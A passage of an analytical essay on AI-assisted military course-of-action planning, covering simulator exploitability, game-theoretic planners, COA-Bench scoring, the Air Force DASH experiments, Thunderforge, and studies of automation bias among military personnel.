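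Better simulators reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if it ranks one plan above another that is actually better. The paper proves that, over a broad enough range of plans, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the plans exactly as reality does or scores them all the same. The range has to allow small continuous adjustments, such as raising the probability of an attack from 40 to 41 percent.

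These reversals may do little harm, because the two plans may be nearly equal or both so poor that no search would choose them. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which serious reversals can't occur. This is more reassuring for a company planning the next half hour than for a headquarters planning a month.

Simplified models carry an extra risk because they can predict a result accurately but mispredict how it would change under a different plan. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), a paper on controlling fluid flow, tested fast approximations of a detailed simulation. One approximation's predictions had a correlation of 0.9996 with the detailed results, but the correlation was only 0.459 for how the result would change if the controller acted differently. An optimizer depends on the second kind of prediction because it improves a plan by changing it.

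The paper's remedy is to compare the predicted changes with those from the detailed simulation, using pass marks fixed in advance, before the optimizer uses the fast model. Planners could do something similar by moving one battalion in both simulators and checking whether the score changes by the same amount. Checking only that both simulators predict the same winner for a typical plan would miss the fault.

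### What a second simulator can catch

SCEPTER's second stage protects against some of this. If the fast model lets tanks cross a cliff and the detailed one doesn't, a plan that relies on the crossing will fail in the second stage. But if a staff sends only ten finalists out of 100,000 to the detailed simulator, the other 99,990 are never checked there. The fast model may have wrongly rejected a better plan, perhaps because it left out the terrain that made the plan work. Running a random sample of the rejected plans through the detailed simulator would give some idea of how often this happens.

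A fault in the detailed simulator is harder to detect, because the fast version inherits it. DARPA's *Improving Battle Planning through AI* (2025) calls for small companies to build fast approximations for judging plans, with a target speed of 100,000 times real time. In its answers to bidders' questions, DARPA says it will measure accuracy against the simulators the companies started from. This is the right test of whether a company has copied a simulator correctly, but a perfect copy of a simulator with the wrong missile range would get full marks. Only a separate check of the original against firing data could find the error, and formal accreditation exists partly for that purpose.

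DARPA expects to supply more than 100,000 plans for the software to judge. It wants a spread of likely outcomes for each plan instead of a single score, which would at least let a planner see how uncertain a result is. It also expects human planners to be able to override the software, but they have little basis for doing so if they can't see why a plan scored well. DARPA considers explanations and audit trails desirable but doesn't require them.

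DARPA wants SCEPTER to produce plans that are "novel and surprising", which makes them hard for humans to review. A plan can surprise an experienced officer because it is clever or because it exploits a bug. Reviewers would defeat the program's purpose by rejecting every strange plan, but they would approve plans that exploit bugs if they deferred to the score. It would probably help them most to see the sequence of events that earned the points, since an officer can object to tanks driving over a cliff without any training in reinforcement learning. Reviewers can also handle only a few plans, so DARPA is developing measures of plan quality to choose which ones they see, and someone has to design those measures as well as the score.

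A newer program, DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026), will combine live sensor data with detailed simulation to offer commanders a varied set of strategies instead of a single optimal one. This leaves more of the decision to the commander and makes Blue harder to predict. But plans with very different tactics can still depend on the same wrong number if they all come from one simulator.

### From poker to war

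Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University founded the company Strategy Robot to apply his work on poker to military problems. According to Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave the company a $10 million contract to study how the methods behind Libratus, his poker program, could work in military simulations. It also held a $2.7 million Air Force contract from December 2020 to August 2022, listed in HigherGov's *Computational Game Theory AI Solution with a Clear Air Force Stakeholder Need*. According to the abstract in that listing, the company had been working on a planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018.

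The abstract argues that most military situations are games of imperfect information, in which neither side sees everything the other has, and that planners using tabletop exercises or "gut feel" explore both sides' options poorly. The National Research Council's account of staffs that produced one real plan and two fillers supports the second point. The abstract cites superhuman results in poker as evidence that software can do better. But poker's rules fix the deck, the legal bets and the value of the chips, and every player knows those rules.

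In May 2026 the Office of the Secretary of Defense asked small companies for a planning engine of this kind. Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026) lists a closing date of June 24. The engine must find approximate equilibria in large zero-sum games by self-play, in which it plays both Blue and Red and improves each against the other. Under the request, as G2Xchange reproduces it, the engine should do this "without requiring a priori assumptions about adversary tactics".

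Self-play can meet that requirement if "tactics" means how Red uses what it has. This is an advantage over CADET, whose developers wrote Red's reactions as rules. But the program still needs inputs for what Red's forces can do and how much each result is worth.

Suppose Blue can take a short route worth 6 points or a long one worth 4, and Red can cover one of them with missiles. If Blue takes the covered route, it loses 10 points times h, the probability that the missiles hit.

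| | Red covers the short route | Red covers the long route |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue takes the short route** | 6 − 10h | 6 |
| **Blue takes the long route** | 4 | 4 − 10h |

If the simulator's data put the hit probability, h, at 0.1, the short route is better for Blue whatever Red does. In self-play, Blue learns to take the short route every time, Red learns to cover it, and the program forecasts 5 points for Blue. If h is really 0.5, Blue gets 1 point. With the correct figure, Blue would have chosen each route half the time and averaged 2.5. The program worked out Red's best missile placement without being told it, but the plan failed because the hit probability was wrong.

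The same distinction applies to the word "approximate". A solution is within ε of an equilibrium if neither side could gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone. If every payoff in the model is within δ of the true one, and the real sides have only the options in the model, the solution is within ε + 2δ of an equilibrium in the real game. More computing time reduces ε but not δ, which depends on the data and values that people supplied.

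The request also assumes a zero-sum game, so the program gets Red's values by reversing Blue's, as PROTECT did. A Red leader who would accept heavy losses for a symbolic victory may choose actions that the program scores as blunders, and self-play would never prepare Blue for them. As in Boston, Blue's guarantee still holds despite this error if Blue's own payoffs are right.

In G2Xchange's text, the most important test is whether the engine can beat experienced red teams. This is demanding, and a much better test than whether a plan looks professional. Govly's *SBIR Solicitation* adds that the company must demonstrate the engine in the government's own simulators. As in RAID's games, the human players would use the same data as the engine, so a win would not show that the data are right.

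A July 2026 request from Special Operations Command, concerning a swarm of at least 200 drones, states the need for values more openly. Sweetspot's *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026) lists "encoding Commander's Intent into a formal utility function" among the requirements. Someone therefore has to turn a few sentences about a mission's purpose into numbers, including how many drones a target is worth. An engineer can write that function, but the commander has to understand it well enough to object to it.

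The Air Force plans to use the same tools to explore plans for both sides in its war games. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, as saying on November 30 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for Blue. Niewood hopes that simulated personalities for commanders will help, but warns that adversaries may think differently. A simulated Chinese commander's personality would be another assigned value, and it would be hard to check because China has fought no major regional war recently to compare it with.

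### A score with three weights

The military systems in this group publish little about their scoring. COA-Bench, a small public test bed for planning software, prints its formula in full. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, built it from invented scenarios and stress that it is no operational planner. Each plan gets a quality score:

quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

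Two invented plans show how much depends on the weights.

| | Effectiveness | Cost | Risk | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan 1** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| **Plan 2** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Plan 2 ranks higher under the default weights. Moving a tenth of the total weight from cost to effectiveness puts plan 1 ahead, and a shift of only 0.02 makes the two tie. Raising plan 1's effectiveness from 0.80 to 0.82 also produces a tie. No staff could defend a difference that small, so the formula can't separate these plans.

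COA-Bench's scenarios include suppressing air defenses and evacuating civilians. A commander would probably accept more risk to aircrews in the first than to evacuees in the second, and a single set of default weights can't reflect that.

Army staffs do much the same arithmetic in the decision matrix, multiplying each plan's score on a criterion by that criterion's weight and adding the results. They often use ranks as the scores, with 1 for the best plan. Plan 1 ranks first on effectiveness and second on cost and risk, so with the default weights its total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.5. Plan 2's total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.5. The same opinions and weights put plan 2 slightly ahead before, but they now produce a tie because ranks don't show how far apart the plans' scores are, as in the Tannenberg case.

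The staff's matrix is much easier to challenge than an automated score. Officers apply it to a few plans they have already war-gamed, so a colonel who thinks the wrong plan won can look at the weights and dispute them. A search applies the score to every plan it considers. If the weight on cost is too high, the staff never sees expensive plans that might have worked, so they don't know to ask about them.

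Charles River's earlier tool would keep both plans, since plan 1 is more effective and plan 2 is cheaper and safer. A person would then choose between them. This is practical when the filter leaves only two or three plans. COA-Bench suggests that it often might, since a similar comparison kept about two of every eight Red plans on average.

### Eight replies to choose from

Vidra and colleagues ran 50 scenarios, made from five templates and ten random starting points, to see how Blue's plans fared when Red chose its plan more carefully. Within each scenario, Blue's plan stayed the same. Blue won 46 of 50 simplified war games when Red used a single random plan, and 41 when Red drew eight random plans and used the one with the highest quality score. A plan can look weaker against the best of several replies than against one, which is a good reason to test it against more than one enemy course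 of action.

The effect is modest, a net change of five games, and the 50 scenarios are variations on five situations. The number of replies is also an assigned value. COA-Bench measures Blue's advantage as (Blue's quality − Red's quality + 2) / 4, so 0.5 means the plans are equally good. Multiplying a published average by 4 and subtracting 2 gives Blue's average lead in quality.

| Replies Red can choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
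|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue's advantage score** | 0.516 | 0.498 | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.479 |
| **Blue's lead in plan quality** | 0.064 | −0.008 | −0.040 | −0.060 | −0.084 |

Blue's lead disappears as soon as Red has two plans to choose from, and the score is still falling when Red has sixteen. An analyst who considers only one Red reply would therefore judge Blue's plans better than Red's, but would no longer do so after considering a second.

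The table shows that with eight replies, Blue's plans are worse than Red's on average, yet Blue wins 82 percent of the games. The war game multiplies each side's raw combat power by the quality of its plan and by a score for how well the plan follows doctrine. Blue's advantage probably comes from the combat power the scenarios assign to it. If so, the win rate mostly reflects the forces the developers gave each side, and only partly the planning that COA-Bench is meant to compare.

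A more basic limitation is that the advantage formula subtracts one plan's quality from the other's and ignores how the two plans interact. Red's best reply is therefore always the plan with the highest quality, whatever Blue does. In a payoff matrix built this way, one row would dominate all the others and nobody would need a mixed strategy. At Tannenberg, by contrast, the best German plan depended on where the Russians attacked. COA-Bench can measure how hard Red has searched, but its advantage score can't reward a Red plan for exploiting a weakness in Blue's.

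Vidra and colleagues also tested a group of software agents that propose Blue plans from five viewpoints, such as intelligence and supply, and revise the best two after other agents criticize them. The group's plans reached an advantage of 0.509 when Red had four replies to each plan. The original Blue plans reached 0.485, but Red had eight replies in that test. With four replies, the original plans reached 0.490, so the fairer estimate of the gain is about 0.019 instead of 0.024.

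The group chose a revised plan in 76 percent of scenarios. A revision adds actions meant to reduce the risk that a critic pointed out, and the doctrine score gives credit for reducing risk. The revised plans scored better, but the pressure from Red's strongest reply fell by only 0.002, which is within the margin of error. There is no clear sign that the added precautions worked, so the score may have rewarded plans just for including them.

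### A setting that did nothing

COA-Bench lets users frame a scenario, for example in a way that favors Blue. During development, the program stored this setting as a label but never used it when it generated plans. When Vidra and colleagues tested whether framing changed the results, they therefore got a difference of exactly zero, and it looked as if the planning software was immune to framing.

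This is a program error, and verification is the right check for it, but it looks like the result a careful analyst hopes for, in which changing an input doesn't change the forecast. In the Tannenberg matrix, raising the 2 to 14 really had no effect, because the other cells determined the solution. A staff that sees zero effect in a sensitivity analysis has to find out whether the input really makes no difference or the program is ignoring it. The simplest way is to set the input to an absurd value. If giving Red no ammunition leaves the forecast unchanged, the program isn't using the ammunition figure.

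Vidra and colleagues found the fault because their files recorded the setting, the generated plans and the scores separately, so they could see that the plans were identical. In a system that reports only a final ranking, an intelligence officer could spend a day refining an estimate that the software does not use.

They then changed the program so that the framing alters a plan's stated objective. A framing that favors Blue can also add a type of action that raises the doctrine score. The same test then gave a difference of 0.066. That figure depends on what the developers chose to add, and Vidra and colleagues don't offer it as an estimate of how framing affects real planners.

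## DASH and Thunderforge: planning tools tested against human staffs

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments that compared planning software with people, whereas COA-Bench compares software with software. The experiments were called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The people were mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. They often have minutes to plan, while an Army staff has hours or days.

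DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the DASH format. The Air Force has divided command and control into separate decisions, and each sprint covers one of them. Crews first work through a scenario with the tools they use at their home stations, which sets a baseline. Programmers from the Air Force and several companies watch them, write software over about two weeks, and test it with the crews in similar scenarios.

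DASH-1 dealt with deciding which actions against something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. Fuel and range largely settle what is possible, and the rules of engagement settle what is permissible, but someone has to supply a value before software can work out what is desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software cut decision time to a seventh and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". But the crews did the unaided run first, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The CADET trial at Fort Leavenworth had guarded against this by having its two groups swap methods.

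| | DASH-1 | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Month in 2025** | April | July | September |
| **Task** | Identify suitable actions | Match a weapon to a target | Build a course of action |
| **Teams writing software** | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| **Speed** | Decisions seven times faster | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Under 1 minute, against 19 minutes |
| **Quality** | Errors on a par with people | Errors on a par with people, but some plans not viable | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
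| **Counts in the official release** | No number of problems | About 20 problems, and over 6,000 solutions from each of two companies | No number of operators or plans |

### Ten plans in eight seconds

The speed figures for DASH-2 come from Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program behind the experiments. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that staff made three plans in about 16 minutes and software made ten in "roughly eight seconds". The software therefore made 400 times as many plans per minute, but a commander would get a set of options only 120 times sooner.

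Claude also said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The faults were subtle. For example, he said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

The official release, published days earlier, was more favourable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be true, because the crews made mistakes too. But software and crews can make different kinds of mistakes even if their error rates are equal. A program that fails to account for cloud will probably do so in all ten plans, which leaves the commander with less real choice than ten plans would seem to offer.

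Some of the errors appear to have been of this kind. According to the release, a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised its tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, so one fault accounted for at least two-thirds of that tool's bad recommendations. The release gives no comparable percentage for the crews, so readers cannot check how close the "on par" results were.

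Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 percent of one tool's solutions were invalid, a person checking all 6,000 at ten seconds each would need almost 17 hours to find the 1,800 bad ones. In practice, the battle manager looks at the top of a ranked list. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the program's director, as saying that the software ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. Ranking by intent requires a rule, and the developers had two weeks to write theirs, often with battle managers beside them.

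### Who left out the clouds

Claude attributed the faults to how developers build an algorithm and to a schedule too short for "all the checks and balances". But Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the sprints, told DefenseScoop that some experiments produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not provided variables for weather. If that explains the infrared case, the software may have computed correctly from incomplete data.

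In an invented example, an infrared missile hits 80 percent of the time in clear sky and 20 percent in cloud, while a radar-guided missile hits 60 percent of the time in either. If the table lists only the clear-sky figures, the software picks the infrared missile every time. If the table also lists the cloud figures, the infrared missile's average hit rate comes out as 0.8 − 0.6c, where c is the chance of cloud, so it is the better choice only when c is below one-third.

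Finney pointed out that a person would consider the weather automatically, so battle managers are likely to notice a missing weather column. They are much less likely to notice an error in the 80 percent figure unless they know the missile's test record.

### 97 percent against 48

By September the task had grown to a full course of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. The problems ranged from a standard airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official release from January 2026, Henley reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". Software could produce plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

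The comparison is between the best tool and all the humans. If all seven tools were equally good and each produced 30 plans, with each plan having an 80 percent chance of being viable, the highest score would still average about 89 percent. This kind of luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 points, but it may have inflated the best tool's score. The release gives no results for the other tools, which could have done much worse.

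It also leaves out how many operators took part and how many plans they made. If the percentages are simple shares of plans, a score of 97 percent requires at least 29 plans (28 out of 29), and 48 percent requires at least 21 (10 out of 21). Even with samples that small, chance would be a poor explanation for the gap if each plan counts as a separate trial. The plans may not be separate trials, though, because a tool that misreads one problem can get every plan for that problem wrong. Thirty plans for three problems are therefore weaker evidence than 30 plans for 30 problems.

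The release also does not define "viable" or report who scored the plans and whether they knew which ones came from software. The judges who evaluated CADET did not know which plans were software-generated.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund acknowledged that the organizers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, gave them an hour, and put them under stress. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience with electronic warfare. The crews also lacked their usual networks and real performance data, which are classified, and worked with unclassified approximations instead.

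Some of this is fair, since war also brings stress and unfamiliar problems, and software that can handle both is useful. But the 48 percent figure comes from people working outside their specialty with stand-in data, so it is not a general failure rate for military planners. An experienced crew planning a routine strike might do far better.

The 97 percent figure needs a similar reservation. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. She may have been using one of the weaker tools, or "viable" may have been a minimum standard that a plan could meet while still needing a lot of work.

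The result also doesn't show that developers had fixed the weather fault from July. People added weather by hand in DASH-3, through announcements such as an airfield closure or a delay. Finney told SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that weather was a key focus of the experiment, while Ohlund said in the official release that it was not a primary one. Either way, a closed airfield is easier for the software to handle than cloud that blocks an infrared sensor, because the announcement states the consequence, whereas with cloud the software has to connect a weather report with a property of the weapon.

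### Twenty pages of guidance

Before the experiment, people and software received the same package of about 20 pages. According to Breaking Defense, it included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, with data such as how likely each was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, the people forgot or misremembered some of this information, whereas the computer, Ohlund said, does not forget.

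However, the best tool's developers "had normalized all the data, had adjusted every bit of spreadsheets" and had translated the written guidance into a form their program could use. Some of that is clerical work, such as putting every range into the same unit, but translating written guidance can involve judgement. If a commander wants a drifting ship protected without provoking anyone, a developer may have to decide how much danger to the ship to accept in order to avoid firing first. That decision becomes an assigned value that the commander may never see.

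The 97 percent therefore reflects the work of both the developers and the software. A fairer comparison would have given the crews an equally well-prepared package, or made every tool work from the raw one. The crews had so much to remember that they might still have lost, but probably by a smaller margin.

For real operations, it matters more whether the judges who rated plans "viable" checked the figures in the tables or only checked that the plans were consistent with them. A plan might need a jammer, a decoy and a missile all to work, with listed probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the three are independent, the plan succeeds about 50 percent of the time. If each true probability is 0.1 lower, it succeeds about 34 percent of the time. The route, fuel and timing are the same in both cases, so a judge working from the listed figures would have no reason to fail the plan.

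"Viable" most likely meant consistent with the package and tactically sensible. Agreement with real weapons is very unlikely to have been the standard, because the Air Force had deliberately replaced the real performance data with approximations, though experienced judges might have objected to a figure they knew was badly wrong. This is a reasonable standard for an experiment about planning from given data, but it doesn't test the data. Anyone who later loads the classified tables into such a tool will have to validate them separately.

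### One tool's output, another tool's input

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If software performed each step correctly 97 percent of the time, and errors were independent and uncorrected, only about 67 percent of plans would contain no errors.

In May 2026 the Air Force began joining steps together in an experiment called MASH (the M stands for "Multi-"). *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes three tools used in sequence. The first recommends actions against a target, the second ranks weapons for each action, and the third adds the supporting forces. In each run, the three tools came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

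In such a chain, one tool's computing error becomes the next tool's input error. If the first tool fails to apply a rule that forbids a strike, the second can still rank weapons for the strike correctly, and the third can still arrange tankers for it. Testing the second or third tool alone would not reveal the mistake. The operator reviewing the finished plan would have to go back to the first step to find it.

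One battle manager said his team now completed five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that analysis of the data was still under way, so no measure of accuracy accompanied the gain in speed.

A later sprint moved closer to the solvers described earlier. Ohlund says in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the sprint "focused on game theory" and gave crews ambiguous problems with trade-offs and no perfect answer. The release has no accuracy figures. Problems like these need a different kind of score, because two competent officers can weigh the same trade-off differently and both produce viable plans.

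### COA-GPT: comments on the plan, not on the values

Army researchers had tried a language model as a planner before DASH began. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a description of the terrain, a list of units and excerpts from doctrine. The model assigned an order to every Blue unit, and a person could comment on the plan in ordinary English and get a revised version. The researchers then simulated the plan in StarCraft II, using the TigerClaw scenario, the attack across a dry riverbed that had been used to train the artificial commander.

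The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert on average. It needed seconds to make a plan, while the strongest earlier program had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. But it lost more Blue units than the other methods, which Goecks and Waytowich suggest was because its units followed their opening orders to the end, while the expert and the trained programs could redirect their units throughout the battle. The enemy mostly held fixed positions at the crossings, so such rigid plans might have done worse against a more active opponent.

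People still set the scoring, using the same points as in the earlier StarCraft experiment. But the prompt left the model to make a judgement that staffs usually make, telling it to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five screening tests. A model told to explain why a plan's losses and risk are acceptable will probably give a reason, whether or not a commander would take the risk.

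The human comments didn't test those reasons. The researchers used the same two comments throughout, both about which units should go where, such as sending the aviation units against the enemy's aviation. Scores rose after the comments, so the model could evidently follow them. Nobody asked it to defend its view of acceptable risk or to plan against a Red that behaved differently.

People could also make mistakes in the prompt. In its sample plan, an order for an aviation unit lists an infantry unit's identification number. The error seems to have done no harm, but a reviewer who checked only the unit data and the score would have missed it.

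### Thunderforge

Thunderforge extends this approach to much larger headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit awarded Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025, with US Indo-Pacific Command and European Command as the first users. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the military wanted summaries of large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, automated war games, and comparisons of the advantages and risks of each course of action. Microsoft supplies language models. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Anduril is connecting Scale AI's language-model technology to its own modeling and simulation software.

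Thunderforge uses agents, which are language models that carry out a series of tasks with the help of other software. An IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes agents that criticize a war plan from the viewpoint of different military domains and point out weaknesses planners may have missed. The finished system is also meant to query internal databases and run military simulations. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of its functions in a June 2025 tabletop exercise. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) identifies it as Pacific Sentry, in which the headquarters and its component commands face a simulated enemy.

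Bryce Goodman, who led the program, warned that a language model might present a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simulator with a decent map would catch that error, but it would miss a missile range set to twice the real figure, because it takes the range from the scenario. Connecting language models to simulators should therefore remove many absurd plans, but it offers little protection if the agent enters wrong data when it sets up the simulation.

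### Where the 36 percent comes from

In the fall of 2026, promotional material for Thunderforge began to include a measured result. *Media Monitor* (2026), an October item on the site Newsroom America, summarizes a Breaking Defense text about a Scale AI eBook. According to the summary, "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The summary doesn't name the organization. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page offering the eBook, repeats the number, also without naming a tester.

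The claim should therefore count as Scale AI's own until someone identifies the tester and publishes the test. The control groups suggest a proper comparison, but the number of teams, the tasks and the grading rules also matter, as DASH-3 shows. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026) called such agents "already proven" in American pilot systems but left "operational evidence" to later papers.

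The claim also covers only mission analysis on the first page but all "strategic and operational planning time" on the second. If mission analysis takes 30 percent of a staff's planning time, a 36 percent saving there shortens the whole process by about 11 percent. Even "36 percent faster" could mean either that a ten-hour job now takes 6.4 hours, or that the teams worked at 1.36 times their old rate and would finish it in 7.4.

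It also matters which part of mission analysis gets faster. Summarizing reports faster has almost no downside, but shortening the argument about what Red wants would remove a check on the adversary model. Grading the quality of the output might not reveal that loss, because a well-written document can contain a wrong assumption.

### When the machine proposes the values

At Tannenberg and in Boston Harbor, people chose the values and the machine computed with them. An agent that sets up a simulation can choose the values itself, including where Red's missiles are, how far they fly and how Red's commander reacts. A planner then only has to approve them. *Media Monitor* reports that building a scenario used to take weeks of specialist coding and that agents can do it in hours.

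A staff that can build a scenario in hours can build several, with different assumptions about Red, and see whether its plan works in all of them. An agent can suggest the third and fourth enemy plans that staffs tend to leave out. Its designers could also make it attach a source to every number, which would give a reviewer more to check than Cantwell's unsourced 3.

Approving a number takes less thought than choosing one, though. An officer needs a reason to estimate a particular hit probability, but can approve the agent's estimate simply by having no objection to it. In the earlier two-route example, Blue should always take the short route if Red's missiles have a 10 percent chance of hitting, but only half the time if they have a 30 percent chance. An officer who would have approved either figure has let the software decide how often Blue takes the short route. Automation bias makes such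 approval more likely.

The number of inputs adds to the problem. Reviewing 3,000 inputs at half a minute each would take 25 hours, which could easily be longer than the agent took to write them. If 30 are wrong and a planner checks 100 at random, the chance of missing all 30 is more than one in three. Planners would do better to start with the inputs that can change the recommendation, and they could use the time saved on building the scenario to find them.

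Agents that criticize a plan could act as something like a red team, but only if they don't share the errors of the agents that prepared it. In the text that beSpacific reproduces, Scale AI says that each agent draws on a range of models. That should help against a fault specific to one model, but not if every agent reads the same outdated report on a missile.

Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of public sector, describes the planner's new role as a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that "on the loop" means the computer makes the recommendations and does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and the person makes some final decisions. Setting priorities means applying values. If the software ranks 300 options mainly by expected losses and the commander cares most about time, the fastest plan may be ranked 40th, too low for the commander to see. The commander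 would still make the final decision, as Finney promised people always would, but only among the options ranked high enough to be seen.

A commander can regain some control by approving the ranking rule before the software applies it. For the other inputs, a staff could record which values the software proposed, which ones a person changed, and who approved the rest. A red team could then begin by checking the values that were approved without changes.

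## Experiments on whether people correct a wrong recommendation

Recent experiments with military participants point to much lower rates of acceptance than the 60 to 80 percent given in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026), and the largest found no automation bias. The paper gives that range for people in high-stakes settings, even when the automated advice is demonstrably wrong. Many writers on military AI likewise assume that planners will usually approve whatever the software proposes.

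People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Most of the experiments test whether people notice a wrong answer. Far fewer test whether they notice a wrong input.

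### West Point cadets and aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. An adviser then suggested an answer, and the cadet could keep or change the original one. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

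They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn's study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. When the AI was wrong on an easy aircraft, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. (Kahn and colleagues also give figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but those are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.)

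The gap is large enough to be convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps. The cadets knew more about AI, but AI background did not predict these errors once the analysis controlled for the other differences. The cadets were also all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier.

AI background did matter in the full nine-country sample. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust the algorithm, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and people with the strongest background did better. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

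The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in most workplaces, but in this experiment the description of testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who hears that a planning model has passed its tests might likewise be less careful about checking the numbers entered that morning, which the tests did not cover.

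### How often the cadets refused good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably much too high. Cadets received AI advice in 44 percent of the 1,180 easy trials, or about 519. The published comparison covers 516 trials, so it seems to include every easy trial with AI advice, even those in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice.

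The AI would have been right in about half of the 516 trials, or 258, and the paper reports 229 rejections among them. If all 229 were real refusals, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89 percent of those 258 trials, but in practice rounds they got 77 percent right. The table uses that practice score to estimate what happened in the easy trials.

| | Cadet's first answer right | Cadet's first answer wrong |
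|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | About 199 trials, nothing to correct | About 59 trials, 29 corrected |
| **AI wrong** | About 199 trials, 20 changed to the wrong answer | About 59 trials, AI agreed with the mistake |

On this estimate, the cadets accepted about half of the corrections they needed and about a tenth of the wrong ones. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the real first answers were probably somewhat worse. The cadets could still evidently tell good advice from bad much of the time. They rejected about 30 useful corrections and accepted 20 harmful ones, far from the published ratio of more than 11 to 1.

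The bottom right cell matters most for planning. In those trials the AI confirmed a mistake the cadet had already made, which gave the cadet no reason to look again. The same thing happens when a staff and its software share a wrong assumption about the enemy.

### Israeli personnel and strike approvals

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, describes two experiments on targeting decisions. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real military decision aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This difference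 disappeared when the information was more detailed.

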